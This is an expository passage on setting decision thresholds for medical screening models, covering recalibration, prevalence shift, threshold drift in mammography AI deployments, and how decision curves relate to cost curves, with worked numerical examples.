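Isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of people at that score who had the disease. Where the share falls as the score rises, the method merges neighbouring scores until it no longer does. In the invented population, 40 of the 100 people who scored 80% have the disease, so their score becomes 40%. The other groups' scores also become their true risks, and the formula again selects A–B at R = 9.

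Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve that converts scores into risks. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit every irregularity in the data, but a few unusual cases are less likely to distort it.

According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, searching for the lowest-cost cut-off is the same as applying isotonic regression and then using t = c. The search therefore has the same weaknesses as isotonic regression. They cite evidence that isotonic regression overfits more than Platt scaling when data are scarce, and warn that a small or unrepresentative sample can make the probabilities worse.

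In *Brier Curves*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues trained a naive Bayes model on half of a public dataset, recalibrated it by isotonic regression on that same half, and tested it on the other half. Recalibration moved the Brier curve closer to the envelope overall, but failed over about a fifth of the range.

### Why a searched threshold looks better than it is

Some cut-offs on an envelope look best partly by luck, and we can use the invented population to calculate how much this matters. Suppose researchers test the original, calibrated model on 1,000 people, with 10 from group A, 40 from B, 50 from C and so on. Group C has 4 cases on average, too few to make flagging it worthwhile at R = 9. But in about 21% of samples it has six or more, and flagging it looks worthwhile. In about 13% of samples, group B has three or fewer cases and looks as if it should be left out. Altogether, the search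 selects the wrong cut-off in about 31% of samples, even if we count ties as correct.

Scaled up to 10,000 people, the lowest cost in the sample averages about 1,250 false-alarm units, but the lowest achievable cost in the full population is 1,300. The cut-offs that the search selects would cost about 1,340 on average in that population. The formula would always give the cut-off A–B, which costs 1,300.

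That comparison favours the formula because the scores are calibrated by construction. In practice the scores also come from a model fitted to data, which can overfit before anyone chooses a threshold. In *Brier Curves*, a decision tree for credit ratings had a Brier score of 0.042 on its training data and 0.126 on new data. Pruning the tree, which removes branches that rest on few cases, worsened the training score to 0.068 but left the score on new data at 0.126.

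Testing the chosen threshold on new data would show its real cost, but this is difficult in screening because each dataset needs enough people with the disease. Where data allow, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend calculating the expected cost under several ways of setting the threshold before choosing one. If the formula does nearly as well as searching for the best threshold, there is little reason to search.

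### A sweep with 7,129 people

Two papers from 2026 searched for the best threshold at a series of cost ratios. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) audited autism screening models that used two public datasets, one of toddlers and one of older children and adults. The model in its threshold search used only age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism. In the table, recall is sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged people who are positive. The last column follows from recall, precision and the share of positives in the data.

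| Cost ratio R | Threshold by formula | Threshold by search | Recall | Precision | Share of people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 50.0% | 60.7% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 72.9% | 52.4% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 99.8% | 41.2% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 100% | 41.0% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 100% | 41.0% | 87% |

A recall of 100% at a threshold of 0.02 could mean that the model simply flags everyone. If it did, its precision would equal the share of positives in the data, which is 2,532 of 7,129, or 35.5%. Its precision is actually 41.0%, so it flags about 87% of people, and practically none of the other 13% are positive. The rule is very crude, but it is better than flagging everyone because it avoids about 13 false alarms per 100 people and misses almost nobody.

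The difference between the searched threshold of 0.02 at R = 10 and the formula's 0.09 also has little effect on referrals. Fewer than 1% of people have scores between 0.02 and 0.14, so any threshold in that range flags almost the same people. When so few people have scores in a range, one or two of them can determine which threshold the search selects within it.

At ratios of 1 and 2, where more people have scores near the threshold, the two methods agree to within 0.02. This fits with the calibration results, in which the model's predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by about 2 percentage points on average. Isotonic regression reduced that difference to 1.6 points, but Platt scaling raised it to 3.3, so recalibrating a model that is already well calibrated can make its calibration worse.

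The sweep's larger problem is that none of the labels is a diagnosis. Toddlers are labelled positive exactly when they score above 3 on a ten-item questionnaire. In the older group, everyone labelled positive scored at least 6 on a similar questionnaire, but 1,076 people with such scores were labelled negative. A "missed case" is therefore someone whose questionnaire would have come back positive, which a clinic could find out by asking the ten questions. A cost ratio based on the harm of missing autism does not apply to that error.

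Much of what the model learned was also an artifact of how the data were combined. Positives made up 69% of the toddlers but 30% of the older group, and a person's age partly indicates which dataset they came from. Removing the two age variables lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.54, close to guessing. Ben Ammar and Karamti conclude that nobody should use such a model without checking it against clinical diagnoses. Their sweep is a useful example of the method, but it doesn't supply a threshold for autism screening.

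### A sweep with 12 cases

The second paper, *MultiRetNet* (2026), deals with diabetic macular oedema, a build-up of fluid in the centre of the retina that can cause blindness. Islam, Deo and colleagues trained a model on images from a hospital in Dhaka, pairing a photograph of each retina with a cross-sectional scan of the same eye. They tested it on 85 eyes, 12 of which had the condition.

At the default threshold of 0.50, the model found 10 of the 12 positive cases and raised no false alarms. At 0.30, it found all 12, with one false alarm. Islam and colleagues then tested cost ratios from 1 to 20, and the best threshold was always between 0.22 and 0.30. It should have fallen from 0.50 to 0.05 as the ratio rose, according to the formula.

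The ratio makes almost no difference here because the model separates these 85 eyes nearly perfectly. It can find every case with a single false alarm, and the total cost is then one false alarm at any ratio. A lower threshold can only add false alarms, and a threshold high enough to remove the one false alarm would miss at least one case. The results are identical at 0.22 and 0.30, so no eye in the test set scored between them. The upper end of this gap depends on the lowest score among 12 diseased eyes.

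Twelve cases are too few to tell whether a thirteenth would also score above 0.30. If the model's true sensitivity at that threshold were 78%, it would still find all 12 about one time in twenty. On average, it would miss between two and three of every 12 cases, which at R = 20 would cost about 53 false-alarm units, compared with one unit in the study. A lower threshold protects against missing cases that look milder than any of these 12, but it produces more false alarms. The test set contains no information about how common such milder cases are.

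Two features of the study probably make the result look better than it is. Islam and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 85 eyes they used to report its performance. They also split the data by eye rather than by patient, and 202 of their 222 patients contributed both eyes, so the model may have trained on one eye of a patient and been tested on the other. They acknowledge the second problem. The whole dataset has only 47 eyes with the condition, so even a more careful split would leave few of them for choosing a threshold.

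Their advice to lower the screening threshold from 0.50 is sound for anyone who thinks a missed case is worse than a needless referral, but the figure of 0.22 is much less well supported.

### When prevalence changes

Scores that are accurate in one population can be wrong in another where the disease is more or less common. If only the prevalence differs, a simple correction is available. It uses odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, or p / (1 − p). To move from an old prevalence π₁ to a new one π₂, multiply:

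new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

When prevalence falls from 2% to 1%, the multiplier is (1/99) / (2/98), or 0.495. A person in group A has a risk of 40%, or odds of 0.667. Multiplying by 0.495 gives odds of 0.330, which is a risk of 25%. The table shows the adjusted risk for every group after this fall and after a rise in prevalence to 4%.

| Group | Risk at 2% prevalence | Risk at 1% prevalence | Risk at 4% prevalence |
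|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 58% |
| B | 15% | 8% | 26% |
| C | 8% | 4% | 15% |
| D | 3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| E | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

At R = 9, the threshold is 10% in all three columns. As the ROC slopes showed earlier, only A is worth flagging at a prevalence of 1%. At 4%, the best cut-off is to flag A–C. A programme that kept using the old scores would flag A–B whatever the prevalence, which would raise its costs by about 9% at a prevalence of 1% and 14% at 4%.

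A programme can correct the threshold once instead of correcting every score. At a prevalence of 1%, an old score of 18% corresponds to a true risk of 10%, so raising the threshold to 18% has the same effect.

Except for group A, the values in the last column are close to the doubled scores in the earlier example. So if a screening programme adopts a model built in a clinic where the disease is twice as common, the model will give most people a score roughly double their true risk.

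Some developers deliberately create a much larger mismatch. Flores and colleagues point out that many medical models are trained on data with a more even balance of sick and healthy people than clinics have. If a model is trained on equal numbers of each and the true prevalence is 2%, a patient with a 10% risk gets a score of 84%. Giving extra weight to diseased cases during training, as Islam and colleagues did, raises scores in a similar way, which is another reason not to use c directly as the threshold for their model.

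### When the correction fails

The odds correction assumes that only the proportions of people with and without the disease change, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable when the disease produces the features that the model measures. For example, a given kind of tumour looks much the same on an X-ray whether that kind is common or rare.

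The assumption is doubtful when the features come before the disease, as age and smoking do. Suppose prevalence in the invented population fell to 1% because fewer people belonged to the high-risk groups, while the risk within each group stayed the same. Group B's risk would still be 15%, so its score would need no correction. A programme that applied the correction anyway would stop flagging group B. For every 400 people in that group, it would avoid 340 false alarms but miss 60 cases, a net loss of 200 units at R = 9. Flores and colleagues recommend other methods, such as survival analysis, for outcomes that develop over time.

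The cases themselves can also change. A first round of screening removes many of the conspicuous tumours, so those found in the next round may be smaller and get lower scores. Prevalence and sensitivity would then both fall, but the correction would account only for the change in prevalence.

A programme may not know its prevalence exactly. If prevalence could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the right threshold on the original scores at R = 9 ranges from 18% at the lowest prevalence to 5% at the highest. Groups B and C fall in that range, so their scores need to be accurate, while moderate errors in the other three would do no harm. Flores and colleagues propose judging models by their average performance over a plausible range of prevalence instead of at a single value.

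### When the equipment changes

Scores can also shift when the imaging equipment changes, even if the patients are the same. This happened in north-east Scotland, where researchers ran an AI program called Mia on past mammograms from NHS Grampian. At its developer's preset threshold of 0.11, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of 55,916 women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

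The developer then used a sample of local results to calculate a new threshold of 0.29. A second problem came from software upgrades to four mammography machines. The upgrades happened on different dates, and on each machine the share of women whom Mia would recall jumped when the software changed. At the new threshold, the monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and a sudden rise in cancer is implausible because the radiologists' recall rate stayed in much the same range.

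The solution was to use two thresholds, 0.27 for images from the old software and 0.43 for images from the new. So few cancers had been found since the upgrade that the developer needed 35 extra cancer cases to get a stable value for the second threshold. In the 45,444 screens not used for setting thresholds, the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, and the number of cancers flagged fell from 298 of 303 to 277.

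With the original threshold, Mia would therefore have detected 21 more cancers but raised about 16,000 more false alarms, or roughly 760 for each extra cancer. This ratio is far above the cost ratios of 111 and 162 estimated from radiologists' practice. It is somewhat too high, because it counts only cancers that the radiologists found at screening, and some of Mia's apparent false alarms were cancers that were found later.

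Gerald Lip, a radiologist involved in the work, told the University of Aberdeen that Mia had been too sensitive at first and improved markedly after the adjustment. The model was useful, but a bad threshold had made it look unusable. NHS Grampian went on to evaluate it in the routine screening of 10,889 women. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, the researchers also found that it could reduce unnecessary recalls.

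Google's mammography system had a similar problem in London. In 2023, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran it at 12 sites without letting its results affect anyone's care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set the threshold using mammograms from about 2016. In about the first two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

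The system ranked mammograms as well as it had on the older data, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. As with the doubled scores, the problem was a mismatch between scores and risks, which the AUC does not measure. An earlier result in the study suggested this problem. At the chosen thresholds, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model.

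Most studies of mammography AI would not reveal a shift in scores because they test one algorithm at one site on one manufacturer's device, as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out. Updating the AI program can also shift the scores, as Larsen and colleagues found when they compared two versions of Transpara.

Kelly and colleagues relied mainly on the recall rate to detect the problem because it could be estimated much more precisely than sensitivity. The first period covered 3,678 women, enough to estimate the recall rate to within about 1 percentage point. At the trial's average rate, only about 29 of those women would have had a cancer found at screening, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 11 points in either direction.

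But the recall rate can mislead if prevalence has changed. Suppose prevalence in the invented population doubles to 4% and the programme keeps its old scores and its 10% threshold. The share of people flagged rises from 5.0% to 5.9%. A manager who wanted to bring the recall rate back to 5% would raise the threshold, but at R = 9 the programme should lower the threshold to about 5% on the old scores and flag group C as well. Comparing the model's recall rate with that of radiologists reading the same images, as the Scottish researchers did, helps to show whether prevalence has changed. If only the model's rate has jumped, the images or the software are the likelier cause.

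## Decision curves and their exact relation to cost curves

Decision curves are common in medical papers, where cost curves are rare. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curves in *Medical Decision Making* in 2006 to judge whether patients would be better off if doctors used a prediction model. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit against the decision threshold. A single equation converts a decision curve into a cost curve or the reverse, although the two come from different fields and look quite different.

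### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the cases that a model finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The size of the penalty follows from the cost ratio, because rearranging the threshold formula t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) gives

C_FP / C_FN = t / (1 − t) = 1 / R

If finding a case counts as 1, a false alarm therefore counts as −t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 10% this weight is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, because nine false alarms are as bad as one missed case. For n people, with TP true positives and FP false positives,

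NB(t) = TP/n − [t / (1 − t)] × FP/n

The same formula in terms of rates is

NB(t) = π × TPR − [t / (1 − t)] × (1 − π) × FPR

At a threshold of 10% in the invented population, the model flags groups A and B, finding 100 cases and causing 400 false alarms. The penalty for the false alarms is 400/9, or 44.4 cases, which leaves 55.6. Dividing by 10,000 people gives a net benefit of 0.0056. Using the model is therefore as good as finding about 56 cases with no false alarms.

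Missed cases and correct dismissals don't appear in the formula for net benefit, but Van Calster and colleagues explain that it still accounts for them. Its two weights, like C_FN and C_FP, are differences between outcomes. The number of people with the disease is fixed, so each missed case reduces the number of true positives by one.

The general formula, with a profit for each hit and a loss for each false alarm, is much older than decision curves. Millard, in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, traces it to an 1884 paper in *Science* by the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Vickers and Elkin added the idea of taking the weight from the threshold, so that anyone who can name a threshold can calculate net benefit without putting a separate number on each harm.

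### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve normally has two reference lines, which medical papers label "treat all" and "treat none". Flagging no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is 0 at every threshold. Flagging everyone has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 1, so its net benefit is π − [t/(1 − t)] × (1 − π). This equals π at t = 0 and falls more and more steeply as t increases.

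The table gives the heights of all three curves for the invented population.

| Threshold t | Cost ratio R | Groups the model flags | Net benefit of model | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | A–D | 0.0162 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | A–D | 0.0138 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | A–C | 0.0095 | −0.0316 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | A–B | 0.0056 | −0.0889 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | A | 0.0025 | −0.2250 | 0 |
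| 50% | 1 | No one | 0 | −0.9600 | 0 |

To read the graph, a reader first chooses a threshold based on the harms of the two errors, then finds it on the horizontal axis and picks the curve that is highest there. The model is the best of the three options at a threshold of 10%, but at 50% it flags no one, so its net benefit is zero.

A reader who has a range of thresholds rather than a single one can check whether one curve is highest across the whole range. In the invented population, the model beats both reference strategies at every threshold from 1% to 20%, so a committee can agree to use the model without settling on a threshold within that range.

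The two reference lines cross where the threshold t equals the prevalence, here 2%. Without a model, the best risk estimate for everyone is the prevalence, so the sensible default is to flag everyone if the prevalence is above t and no one if it is below. For a rare disease, the lines cross near the left edge of the graph.

A fixed cut-off beats flagging no one only when the share of flagged people who have the disease is greater than t. The cut-off A–B flags 500 people, of whom 100, or 20%, have the disease, so its net benefit is positive for thresholds below 20%. It beats flagging everyone only when the share of unflagged people who have the disease is less than t, and that share is 100 of 9,500, or about 1.1%. The cut-off is useful for thresholds between about 1.1% and 20%, which correspond to the cost ratios of 94 and 4 at the ends of its operating range on the cost plot.

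Net benefit covers only the consequences of the decision to flag, so the burden of running the model on everybody has to be considered separately. Van Calster and colleagues suggest judging whether a gain in net benefit is large enough by the "test tradeoff", which is 1 divided by that gain. In the invented population at 10%, the gain over flagging no one is 0.0056, so the programme has to run the model on about 180 people for each case it finds, net of false alarms. That is a small burden if the score needs only a patient's existing records, but it may be too large if the score needs a scan.

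Standardised net benefit divides net benefit by the prevalence, so that a perfect model scores 1. At a threshold of 10%, the invented model scores 0.0056/0.02, or 28%. This always equals the percentage by which the model lowers expected cost compared with flagging no one. Van Calster and colleagues report that data scientists and clinicians may like this version because it makes populations with different prevalences easier to compare, whereas decision scientists object that prevalence is part of a model's usefulness and should stay in the measure.

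The other variant suits programmes that flag everyone by default. It counts correct dismissals and subtracts a penalty of (1 − t)/t for each missed case. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty is 9, so the cut-off A–B, with 9,400 correct dismissals and 100 missed cases, scores 9,400 − 9 × 100 = 8,500, or 0.85 per person. Compared with sending everyone for follow-up, the model is as good as sparing 85 healthy people for every 100 people screened, without missing any cases.

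### Translating one curve into the other

The Brier curve, the cost curve that sets the threshold equal to c, has the height

BC(t) = 2 × [(1 − t) × π × (1 − TPR) + t × (1 − π) × FPR]

Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and this loss are related by

NB(t) = π − BC(t) / [2 × (1 − t)]

The proof takes three steps. First, divide the loss by 2 × (1 − t):

BC(t) / [2 × (1 − t)] = π × (1 − TPR) + [t / (1 − t)] × (1 − π) × FPR

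Next, multiply out the first term and collect what remains:

BC(t) / [2 × (1 − t)] = π − {π × TPR − [t / (1 − t)] × (1 − π) × FPR}

The expression in curly brackets is NB(t), so swapping the two terms gives the theorem.

Dividing by 2 × (1 − t) only changes the units of the loss to missed cases, because a missed case counts as 2 × (1 − t) on the Brier curve's scale. A perfect model, with no missed cases or false alarms, has a net benefit of π. Any other model has a net benefit of π minus the harm of its errors, measured in missed cases per person. In the invented population at R = 9, flagging A–B gives a loss of 1,300 false-alarm units, equivalent to 144.4 missed cases. Subtracting these from the 200 cases in the population leaves the same 55.6 as before.

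The equation gives the right answer for all three strategies at t = 0.10, where 2 × (1 − t) is 1.8:

| Strategy | Brier-curve loss | Loss ÷ 1.8 | Prevalence minus that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag A–B | 0.026 | 0.0144 | 0.0056 |
| Flag no one | 0.036 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 0.196 | 0.1089 | −0.0889 |

Millard and colleagues derive the theorem differently, using the ROC plot. They solve both definitions for the true-positive rate, and each gives the equation of a straight line. Both lines have the slope t(1 − π) / [(1 − t)π], so their intercepts must be equal, and equating them gives the theorem. Provost and Fawcett's iso-performance lines have the same slope, written in terms of R instead of t as (1 − π)/(πR). Two cut-offs with the same expected cost therefore have the same net benefit.

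Three things follow. The graphs share a horizontal axis, because both set the decision threshold equal to the normalised false-positive cost. They also rank any two models alike at any one threshold. If models 1 and 2 are tested on the same people,

NB₁ − NB₂ = (BC₂ − BC₁) / [2 × (1 − t)]

and since the divisor is positive, the model with the lower loss always has the higher net benefit. Lastly, the reference lines cross at the same place on both graphs. Flagging no one has a loss of 2(1 − t)π and flagging everyone has a loss of 2t(1 − π), and these are equal when t = π.

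A paper that compares models at one agreed threshold can therefore use either graph. The divisor falls from nearly 2 at low values of t towards 0 at high ones, so the two scales can lead to different conclusions only when someone averages or compares results over several thresholds.

The theorem concerns the Brier curve, not the lower-envelope cost curve. Two models can therefore rank differently on a decision curve than on a lower envelope, just as the decision tree and naive Bayes ranked differently under the formula and the search.

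### The upper-envelope decision curve

Millard and colleagues propose adding the counterpart of the lower envelope to the decision graph. At each value of t, they use the weight t/(1 − t) to calculate the net benefit of every possible cut-off, then plot the highest net benefit. This gives the upper-envelope decision curve, which an ordinary decision curve can touch but never rise above.

The curve for a fixed cut-off starts at a height of π × TPR on the left edge of the graph and falls as false alarms are given more weight. Millard and colleagues call it a "decision line", although it bends downwards because t/(1 − t) grows faster than t. The upper envelope is the highest of these curves at each value of t.

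The gap between the two curves is the net benefit that a programme could gain by recalibration alone, without building a new model. The faulty model that doubled every score in the invented population shows how this looks:

| Threshold t | Decision curve with doubled scores | Upper envelope | Gap, in cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0138 | 0.0138 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0063 | 0.0095 | 32 |
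| 10% | 0.0044 | 0.0056 | 11 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.0025 | 25 |
| 50% | −0.0020 | 0 | 20 |

At a threshold of 20%, the faulty model is no better than flagging no one. At 50% it is worse, because the doubled scores lead it to flag group A, whose true risk is only 40%. A reader who saw only the decision curve might discard the model, but the upper envelope shows that the ranking is fine and the scores need correcting.

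The gap is far larger in Millard and colleagues' simulated population, where the scores are badly miscalibrated. Using those scores with a threshold of 30% gives a net benefit of about −0.07, while the best cut-off for the same cost ratio gives about 0.10. Millard and colleagues conclude that recalibration could substantially improve this model's usefulness for thresholds between 10% and 60%.

Part of an upper envelope's advantage, like a lower envelope's, is due to luck when researchers choose the cut-offs from the same data they use to plot it. Millard and colleagues acknowledge that both curves are estimates and suggest using confidence intervals when deciding whether recalibration is worth the effort.

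### What a difference of 0.01 means

At any threshold t, a rise of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to finding one more case per 100 people with no change in false alarms. It is also equivalent to (1 − t)/t fewer false alarms per 100 people with no change in cases found. A fall of 0.01 in the Brier-curve loss is equivalent to 5/(1 − t) fewer missed cases or 5/t fewer false alarms per 1,000 people, so both numbers depend on the threshold.

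| Threshold t | 0.01 of net benefit, per 1,000 people | 0.01 of Brier-curve loss, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 cases or 490 false alarms | 5.1 cases or 250 false alarms |
| 10% | 10 cases or 90 false alarms | 5.6 cases or 50 false alarms |
| 50% | 10 cases or 10 false alarms | 10 cases or 10 false alarms |

Millard and colleagues regard the fixed meaning of net benefit in cases as an advantage, and it probably does make the number easier to explain to a doctor. But a difference that looks small can be large in screening. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which is 0.02 in the invented population, so a difference of 0.01 would be half the maximum. English breast screening finds 9 cancers per 1,000 women, and a difference of 0.01 would exceed the net benefit of finding all of them. A difference of 0.001 is equivalent to one cancer per 1,000 women, or about 2,150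 a year at the programme's current attendance. Rounding net benefit to two decimal places, as is common for diseases that affect a large share of patients, would therefore lose most of the information.

### The ADNEX validation

Van Calster and colleagues calculated both measures for the ADNEX ovarian tumour model in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Here a flag means advanced instead of conservative surgery. They treated a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless advanced operation, so the formula gives a threshold of 10%.

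With the counts tabulated earlier, the model's net benefit at that threshold is

414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 = 0.443

Giving every woman advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.428, which is 97% of the 0.443 achieved with ADNEX. The share is this high because nearly half of the women had cancer. The model's advantage is 0.014, equivalent to treating 1.4 more cancers properly per 100 women, or to avoiding 13 needless advanced operations per 100.

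The model had a higher net benefit than both reference strategies across the 5–40% range of thresholds that clinicians considered reasonable. It also appeared better than both on the plot of expected cost.

Expected cost, with 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm, is (9 × 20 + 164)/894, or 0.385, at the 10% threshold. The translation gives the same number: 9 × (0.485 − 0.443). However, Van Calster and colleagues report an expected cost of 0.35, because they searched for the threshold with the lowest cost and found it at 6%. That cost is 317 false-alarm units for the 894 women, compared with 344 at the 10% threshold. (The match with the 6% threshold that Wynants and colleagues derived for the same model is a coincidence, since their cost ratio was 16.)

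The two results also have a position on Drummond and Holte's cost plot. If the model had got every woman wrong, the cost would have been 9 × 434 + 460, or 4,366 units. The horizontal coordinate, PC(+), is the share that comes from missed cancers:

PC(+) = 3,906 / 4,366 = 0.89

The height at the best cut-off is 317/4,366, or 0.07, and both coordinates match the published ones. The height would be 0.08 at the 10% threshold and 0.11 for operating on everyone.

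The search gives a threshold of 6% rather than the formula's 10% mainly because ADNEX underestimated risk in these women. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the scores with a method similar to Platt scaling, which doesn't change how the women rank. The lowest expected cost was still 0.35, but the threshold that achieved it rose from 6% to 15%, so an original score of 6% represented a risk of about 15%.

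Miscalibration cannot be the whole explanation, because a search on well-calibrated scores should have chosen a threshold near 10%, not 15%. A recalibrated risk of 10% corresponds to an original score of about 4%. The 10% threshold after recalibration has a total cost of 332 units, 15 more than the minimum. That difference is less than the cost of two missed cancers, so a couple of women with unusual scores could account for the remaining discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that the smooth recalibration curve fits poorly at low risks. Either way, these data give little reason to prefer 15% to 10% on the corrected scores.

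Recalibration also shows why Van Calster and colleagues distrust accuracy as a measure. At the 10% threshold, it lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 69% and its Youden index from 0.60 to 0.40, but net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. With the corrected scores, the model missed 7 cancers instead of 20 and produced 269 false positives instead of 164. It therefore added 8.1 false positives for each extra cancer found, just under the 9 that a 10% threshold allows. Accuracy fell because it gives the 105 added false positives and the 13 avoided misses equal weight per error.

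These figures come from the preprint. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It still uses ADNEX as its example and reaches the same conclusions about which measures to report. The recalculations here use only the preprint's counts and rates, and they agree with its net benefit, lowest expected cost and two cost-curve coordinates.

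### Which graph to report

The published article lists four essential things to report for a medical prediction model: the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of scores for people with and without the disease. Millard and colleagues call decision curve analysis the primary method for assessing clinical usefulness, and note that recommendations such as the TRIPOD+AI reporting guidelines refer to it.

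In their detailed guidance, Van Calster and colleagues recommend both net benefit with a decision curve and expected cost with a cost curve, in the same entry. Both measures take the harm of each error into account, and replacing a model's correct probabilities with wrong ones cannot, on average, improve either measure. At most clinical thresholds, it can improve accuracy, the Youden index and F1 (a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged people who have the disease).

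The best argument for cost curves is that one line on Drummond and Holte's plot covers every prevalence. A decision curve describes only the population in which researchers tested the model, so a hospital with a different share of cancers would need a new one. For ADNEX with its cut-off at 10%, the line on the cost plot runs from the false-positive rate, 0.357, on the left to the miss rate, 0.046, on the right. It lies below the line for giving every woman advanced surgery until PC(+) reaches 0.93. At R = 9 this corresponds to a prevalence of 61%, so a specialist centre where more than 61% of tumours are malignant would do better to give every woman advanced surgery than to use this cut-off.

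At a prevalence of 20%, by contrast, ADNEX would be more useful than it was in the validation study. Its net benefit at the same cut-off would be 0.159, compared with 0.111 for operating on everyone, a gain of 0.048 instead of the study's 0.014. Decision curves can handle such a change in prevalence if one puts a new π into the formula for net benefit, but they are less convenient for this than cost curves. Both calculations assume that the model's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful when specialist centres see different kinds of tumours.

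Cost curves also have a different baseline, since a cost of 0 means perfect prediction and a net benefit of 0 means doing no better than flagging no one. Millard and colleagues think perfect prediction is the more natural baseline when software replaces people whose decisions are assumed to be correct. Their example is selecting research papers for a systematic review, which reviewers usually do by hand. For a clinic deciding whether to adopt a model, how it compares with existing alternatives matters more than how close it comes to perfect prediction. The choice of baseline affects what a reader notices first, but a decision curve could also show perfect prediction, as a horizontal line at the height of the prevalence.

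A more substantial disagreement concerns statistical uncertainty. Drummond and Holte draw confidence bands around cost curves. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for other measures but not for clinical usefulness, where they note that using intervals and p-values contradicts the principles of decision analysis. Under those principles, the best choice is the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain that benefit is.

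As with the overlapping bands for A–B and A–C, comparing ADNEX with operating on everyone requires an interval for the difference in net benefit. A rough calculation puts that interval at 0.004 to 0.025, which excludes zero. The 95% interval for ADNEX's own net benefit is 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for operating on everyone and could make the model's advantage look like chance. An interval for the difference also helps with deciding whether to collect more data before adopting the model, which is an important question in decision analysis.

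For a screening programme that tests a model on its own population, a decision curve is probably the better choice, because its units are easier to explain and medical readers already know it. A cost curve is more useful to a developer who wants to sell the same model to several countries.

### Why the peak of the curve is not the best threshold

Kerr, Brown and colleagues cautioned in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (2016), published in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, that a decision curve cannot identify the best risk threshold for recommending an intervention. They warned against choosing the threshold where the curve is highest.

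In the invented population, the model's net benefit rises from 0 at a threshold of 50% to 0.0056 at 10% and 0.0162 at 1%, and reaches its maximum of 0.02 at a threshold of 0, where the model flags everyone. The curve rises towards the left because a lower threshold implies a smaller penalty for each false alarm. Choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit would therefore mean assuming that false alarms do no harm, in which case flagging everyone is best.

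The same warning applies to the lowest point of a cost curve. In the invented population, the Brier curve and the lower envelope both fall to 0 at each end of the horizontal axis, where one of the two errors has zero cost. Picking a low point would again mean choosing a cost ratio because it makes the model look good.

Cost curves let a programme that has fixed its cost ratio choose the cut-off whose cost line is lowest at that ratio. Van Calster and colleagues chose the 6% cut-off for ADNEX this way, holding the cost ratio at 9 and varying only the cut-off on the score. An ordinary decision curve does not allow this choice because it includes only one cut-off at each position, the one where the score equals t. Adding all the decision lines would make the choice possible.

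Some of this confusion arises because "threshold" on a decision curve means both a judgement about harm and a cut-off on the model's score. These are the same number only when the scores are calibrated. For the original ADNEX scores, a clinician who accepts nine needless operations per cancer should read the graph at 10% regardless of calibration, but may need to operate at a score well below 10%.

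Kerr and colleagues add that a decision curve describes a population in which everyone has the same expected benefit and harm from the intervention, and they recommend a separate curve for each such group. In the earlier prostate example, the right threshold was 5% for a man of 55 and 14% for a man of 75. A single curve for both ages would mislead at either threshold, since its height at 5% includes older men who should not have a biopsy at that risk. Cost curves also need to be separate, with the 55-year-olds' curve read at a cost ratio of 19 and the 75-year-olds' at 6.

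## Comparing models over a range of cost ratios

If one model has the lower cost curve at every plausible cost ratio, it is the better choice. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the ratio. Averaging over cost ratios gives a single number for each model, but any average gives some ratios more weight than others, and the commonly used averages give little weight to the ratios that matter in screening.

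### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose a supplier offers a simpler, two-group model for the same invented population of 10,000. The model gives 1,000 people a score of 15%, and 150 of them have the disease. It gives the other 9,000 a score of 0.56%, and 50 of them have the disease. Its scores are calibrated, like those of the original five-group model. The table shows each model's total cost at its best cut-off, in false-alarm units, with the lower total in bold.

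| Cost ratio R | Threshold t | Five-group model | Two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | **700** | 800 |
| 9 | 10% | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 19 | 5% | 2,000 | **1,800** |
| 30 | 3.2% | 2,660 | **2,350** |
| 49 | 2% | **3,050** | 3,300 |
| 99 | 1% | **3,800** | 5,800 |

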